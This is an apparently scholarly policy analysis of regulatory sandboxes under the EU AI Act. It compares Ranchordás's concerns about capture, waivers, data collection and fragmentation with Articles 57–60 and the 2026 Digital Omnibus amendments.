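### Safeguards and trade secrets

Ranchordás and Vinci propose that regulators publish evaluations and give reasons for the measures they adopt. They also expect short trials and varied cohorts to reduce the risk of capture. Publishing evaluations and reasons conflicts with firms' wish to keep their business models private, and Ranchordás and Vinci acknowledge that many firms will not want to share so much. Some firms already find the disclosure rules of sector-specific sandboxes excessive.

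The conflict is smaller if regulators separate the legal terms of a trial from the details of the product. The Italian government could publish which traffic rules it suspended in Milan, for how long, on what conditions and why, without revealing anything about the robot's software. A competitor needs this information to ask for the same treatment, and a court needs it to test whether the difference in treatment was justified, so there is little reason to keep it secret once the trial starts.

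Evaluations are harder to publish when only one firm takes part. A regulator can publish combined results for a cohort of twenty-five firms without embarrassing any of them, but a report on a trial with one robot company would reveal all of that company's collisions and failed deliveries. The regulator could hold back some commercial detail until the trial is over, but it should still publish safety results, because the public bears part of the risk. Some firms will stay away as a result, which is a real drawback, but a firm that will test on a public street only if the results stay secret is a poor candidate for a waiver.

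Short trials are a weaker safeguard because, although they give a firm less time to win over its supervisors, the Canadian platforms kept their special terms after the trials had formally ended. A better safeguard would be a rule that ends relief on a fixed date unless the authority publishes its reasons for an extension and lets outsiders object. Even with such a rule, closing a business with thousands of customers would be unpopular.

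Varied cohorts help when participants have opposing interests, such as when a bank and a start-up want different rules, but they help much less when all the participants want the same rule removed. Allen's account of cognitive capture suggests a remedy that Ranchordás and Vinci don't spell out. Officials would hear regularly from consumer groups and independent researchers during the trial, and would have enough technical staff to question the firm's claims.

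## Her questions about AI sandboxes and the answers in the EU AI Act

EU lawmakers faced many of these problems when they wrote sandboxes into the AI Act. Ranchordás finished her AI article shortly after the European Commission published its proposal on 21 April 2021, so she comments there on that first text. Her 2024 article with Vinci refers to the compromise that the Parliament and the member states reached in late 2023. She does not appear to have published an assessment of the Act as adopted in 2024 or amended in 2026. Any judgement on how well the Act deals with her concerns therefore has to come from other scholars or from comparing the texts.

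### What the 2021 proposal left open

Article 53 of the proposal allowed but did not require national authorities to open AI sandboxes. Firms would follow a specific plan and finish their tests before putting a system on the market. If a system posed a significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, the firm would have to reduce the risk immediately or stop testing until it did. Authorities would coordinate through a European AI board and report every year to the board and the Commission.

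The proposal left eligibility, selection, exit and the participants' rights and duties to later implementing acts, but Ranchordás discusses these as if they were delegated acts. The European Parliament can veto delegated acts, which supplement or amend a law, but not implementing acts, which set uniform conditions for applying a law. The adopted Act uses implementing acts, so Parliament does not have the control she describes over the sandbox rules.

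Ranchordás thought national authorities should choose the participants and work out a realistic timetable with them, but she wanted EU law to specify which forms of relief an authority could offer, for how long, and to how many people or regions. She also found it unclear how many sandboxes each country would have, in which fields, and who would pay for them. She asked for detailed provisions on collecting experimental data, and she worried that national sandboxes would fragment the EU's policy on AI.

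Her most important legal point is that national authorities cannot waive EU law on their own, which also limited the French data protection sandbox. An EU regulation applies directly in every member state and overrides conflicting national law. A German authority can suspend a German traffic rule for a delivery robot if German law allows it, but neither that authority nor the German parliament can suspend the GDPR if the robot's cameras film pedestrians. Ranchordás therefore asked for a clear legal basis at EU level. Without one, a national sandbox can offer AI developers little except advice, because many of the rules they would most like to escape are EU rules.

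### Protection from fines, and few waivers

The 2021 proposal did not relax the rules for sandbox participants, but the adopted Act does to some extent. Under Article 57, an authority may not fine a participant for breaching the Act as long as the firm keeps to its sandbox plan and the terms of participation and follows official guidance in good faith. If the authorities responsible for other laws helped to supervise the project and advised on compliance, they may not fine the firm under those laws either. In Ranchordás's vocabulary this is regulatory comfort, but a regulator cannot withdraw it at will because it is set by statute.

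The value of this protection depends on whether a provider's duties apply during a sandbox trial, which the Act leaves surprisingly unclear. Most of these duties begin when the provider places a system on the market or puts it into service, and a sandbox trial comes before that. On this reading, the Act protects participants from fines they would probably not have incurred anyway.

Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI regulatory sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, thinks the relevant duties probably apply during the trial, and takes the protection from fines as confirmation. If they do, a participant can still break the law, and an authority can declare that it has. Ahern wants the Commission to confirm that sandbox activities do not count as breaches.

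The protection should matter more under the GDPR, which applies as soon as a firm processes personal data, even for a prototype. But it is legally weaker there. The drafters of the AI Act also declared that the Act is not intended to affect the powers of data protection authorities, and an authority that finds a breach may well argue that those powers include fines.

Article 59 comes closest to the explicit EU derogation that Ranchordás said national authorities would need. It lets sandbox participants reuse personal data lawfully collected for another purpose. The system must serve a substantial public interest in an area such as public health, energy or transport. The firm must protect the people concerned and must need the data to meet the requirements for high-risk systems, and anonymised or synthetic data must be inadequate. Ahern suspects that these conditions are too burdensome to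 attract many firms.

Participants remain liable for harm to others. If a hiring tool in a sandbox turns down qualified women, the company may escape a fine, but a rejected candidate can still sue. The authority can suspend the test, temporarily or permanently, if nobody finds an effective way to reduce a significant risk. Ahern fears that liability will keep firms away and suggests compulsory insurance. Insurance seems better than exempting firms from liability, which would leave injured people to bear the losses themselves.

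Lawmakers gave Ranchordás a fairly definite answer on relief: guidance, protection from fines and one narrow derogation. According to The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026), EU governments agreed in December 2026 on common principles for sandboxes in all fields, and these allow temporary exemptions from specific legal requirements. The Commission had proposed the text in September. Divissenko (2026), in *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, sees the proposal as a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up. The text is a non-binding recommendation, so it cannot give a national authority the power to waive the AI Act.

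### Number, fields, money and time

The Act requires every member state to have at least one AI sandbox. Longo, Bagni and Seferi (2025), in *Unboxing the complexity of the AI regulatory sandboxes ecosystem*, identify this duty as what distinguishes AI sandboxes from other sandboxes. A country can share a sandbox with its neighbours, and it can add regional or local ones. The Act therefore answers Ranchordás's question about the number of sandboxes, at least by setting a minimum.

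Article 58 of the EU AI Act lets providers of AI systems in any field apply to a sandbox if they meet the criteria. A national AI sandbox could therefore become the kind of general-purpose scheme that Ranchordás and Vinci trust less than a specialist one. Spain has reduced this problem by accepting only high-risk systems and involving its data protection and medicines agencies.

Funding for the sandboxes is only partly settled. Small firms and start-ups take part free of charge, apart from exceptional costs. The Commission's draft implementing act would let authorities recover costs from larger companies, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission closes consultation on draft Implementing Regulation*. Member states have to fund the rest. In *AI regulatory sandboxes*, a briefing for the European Parliament, Marcelin warns that some authorities may get far more money than others.

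Article 58 requires the sandbox period to be appropriate to the project's complexity and scale, and the authority can extend it. This is close to what Ranchordás wanted. Each sandbox plan must also include a timeframe. But Article 58 does not cap extensions, so an authority could keep a favoured project going for a long time.

### Who takes part, and what authorities learn

Authorities must use "transparent and fair" selection criteria, give applicants a decision within three months, allow "broad and equal access" and keep up with demand. A rejected firm could cite these requirements in court, which gives it more to rely on than the 2021 proposal did. However, authorities will find them hard to meet because close supervision takes a lot of staff time.

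Spain's sandbox is the best example so far. Ahern reports that it received 44 applications and chose 12 projects, which started testing in April 2025. The degree of innovation or technical complexity counted for 20% of the assessment. Officials also wanted a variety of high-risk uses, and the chosen projects include a credit-rating tool and systems that check job applications, transcribe emergency calls, and give early warning of incidents in crowds. This variety exposes the authority to many parts of the law, but one or two systems of each kind are too few for a useful comparison.

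Ranchordás wanted the people who try out a system to be a representative sample, but Articles 57 to 60 do not require this. The omission matters because a face-recognition system that works well on volunteers from a technology company may fail on other people.

The Act's main provision on data collection is the sandbox plan, in which the firm and the authority agree on the trial's objectives, conditions, timeframe, methodology and requirements. They must therefore think about method before they start, but the method concerns the product. Ranchordás also wanted findings about the law itself, such as which rules authorities could set aside and which they should tighten. The Act includes "evidence-based regulatory learning" among the aims of sandboxes, but it does not require a comparison group or criteria for evaluating a rule.

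At the end of a sandbox, the authority writes an exit report on what the firm did, the results and the lessons. The public can see it only if the firm agrees. Authorities also report every year on incidents, good practice and possible changes to the law, but they may publish only an abstract. These rules require much less disclosure than the published evaluations Ranchordás and Vinci recommend to protect against regulatory capture.

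Several later scholars share her view that learning matters more than innovation. Ruschemeier's *Experimental regulation for AI governance with regulatory sandboxes* (2025) introduces a collection of articles in which Armando Guio Español and Pascal Koenig make this case most directly. They observe that people mostly judge sandboxes by the vague standards of innovation and market access, and they want sandboxes to test the rules as well as the technology. Their six cases, among them Brazil, Rwanda and Thailand, come from countries without a comprehensive AI law. Sandboxes there can inform a law before it is written, while in the EU, which already has one, they can at most help lawmakers revise it.

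The EU has already amended the Act once, in 2026, without much help from sandboxes. The main reasons for the amendment were missing technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. As far as is known, only Spain had a sandbox running by then, and its first projects had been testing for little more than a year.

Ruschemeier thinks the cost of sandboxes is justified only if authorities take effective regulation seriously. She finds the Act's drafters concentrated on technical and product safety and neglected the interdisciplinary work that experiments need. She would keep major technology companies out of sandboxes and restrict other well-resourced firms. The Act gives small EU firms priority, but large ones can still apply.

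### Testing without a sandbox

The 2021 proposal did not allow testing in real-world conditions. The adopted Act allows it inside a sandbox and, under Article 60, outside one. A provider of a high-risk system can submit a testing plan to the market surveillance authority, which checks AI systems on the market. The provider can test for six months, with one possible six-month extension. The people involved must generally give informed consent. The test does not count as placing the system on the market, so the provider can run it before completing the conformity assessment, which checks whether the system meets the Act's requirements. The ban on certain uses of AI still applies.

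According to Ruschemeier's summary, Nathan Genicot and Thiago Guimaraes Moraes see this testing regime as the Act's new form of flexibility. A sandbox mainly offers a firm a conversation with the regulator. Genicot and Moraes also find that testing outside a sandbox contributes little to regulatory learning, because firms will use it as a last step before launch. Such testing produces no exit report, and the authority has no duty to give guidance.

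A company that is confident about its product can now test it on real people without the paperwork of a sandbox, and the authority will learn less from the test. This is awkward for anyone who, like Ranchordás, values sandboxes for the evidence they produce. Ruschemeier sees Article 60 as part of a shift during the negotiations towards faster market access, and leaves open whether it will reduce participation in sandboxes. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing* records that the 2026 amendments extended real-world testing further, starting on 2 August.

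Article 60 does have one advantage for equal treatment. Like the Australian class waiver, it does not require officials to choose a small group of participants to benefit.

### Fragmentation and the missing rules

Ranchordás thought that the coordination provisions in the proposal left a risk of fragmentation. Article 58 requires the Commission to adopt an implementing act to avoid fragmentation, and participation in one country's sandbox must have the same legal effects across the Union. But the implementing act must also leave national authorities as much flexibility as possible in running their sandboxes, which makes fragmentation harder to avoid.

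Ahern expects firms to exploit the differences by applying wherever the authority seems most lenient. Mutual recognition could make this worse. Officials in other countries must take a sandbox's exit report "positively into account" when they check whether a system complies, so a generous report from one country is useful in all the others. Longo, Bagni and Seferi favour joint cross-border sandboxes, which would make it harder for firms to seek out lenient authorities and would let small countries pool their experts.

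Much depends on the implementing act, and the Commission has been slow to write it. It published a draft in December 2025 and asked for comments by January. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, commented in March 2026. The Commission was still working out the details at the end of May, according to The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* (2026). It is unclear whether the Commission has since adopted a final text.

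Meanwhile, the EU amended the Act on which the draft is based. The amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the deadline for every member state to have a sandbox in operation. It moved that deadline to 2 August 2027. It also requires the implementing act to cover the governance of sandboxes, including the role of data protection authorities and coordination between countries.

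The Omnibus also allows the AI Office, the Commission's body for AI, to open a sandbox at EU level. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* reports that small firms, start-ups and slightly larger companies known as small mid-caps will have priority there. A single EU sandbox would avoid fragmentation for the systems it accepts, but the AI Office does not have to create one. Ranchordás's worry is therefore only partly addressed, and will remain so at least until the common rules are final.

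### Few sandboxes, and perhaps few applicants

In June 2025, Ahern found one AI Act sandbox running, in Spain. Five other countries were preparing theirs, four had said they intended to set one up, and sixteen had published no detailed plans. (Greece is missing from her list.) In 2026, Marcelin still counted only Spain's, but he relied on Ahern's figures. There may be more by now. Finland, for example, had expected its sandbox rules to be in force by February 2026.

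The new deadline leaves firms little time to benefit. The rules for high-risk systems in areas such as hiring and credit apply from 2 December 2027, according to *AI Act* (2025), a timeline the European Parliamentary Research Service updated in October 2026. If a country opens its sandbox on the last permitted day and takes the full three months to decide on applications, its first participants will start about a month before those rules take effect. The rules for AI built into regulated products apply from August 2028, which leaves firms more time.

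Ahern also doubts that many firms will want to take part. They would have to show trade secrets to officials who may be dealing with their competitors, and reveal weaknesses that could lead the authority to halt the test. In return they would get advice and an exit report. The report may speed up the conformity assessment, but it does not create a presumption that the system complies with the Act. A firm gets that presumption by following harmonised standards, the technical specifications that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. This route is still mostly theoretical, because the standards bodies had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems by October 2026.

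Once the others arrive, the sandbox will probably appeal mainly to small firms that cannot afford good advice. People who advise on the Act have told Ahern that larger companies may feel confident enough to do without the sandbox. Helping small firms is a reasonable use of public money, but regulators would then learn least about the companies whose systems reach the most people.
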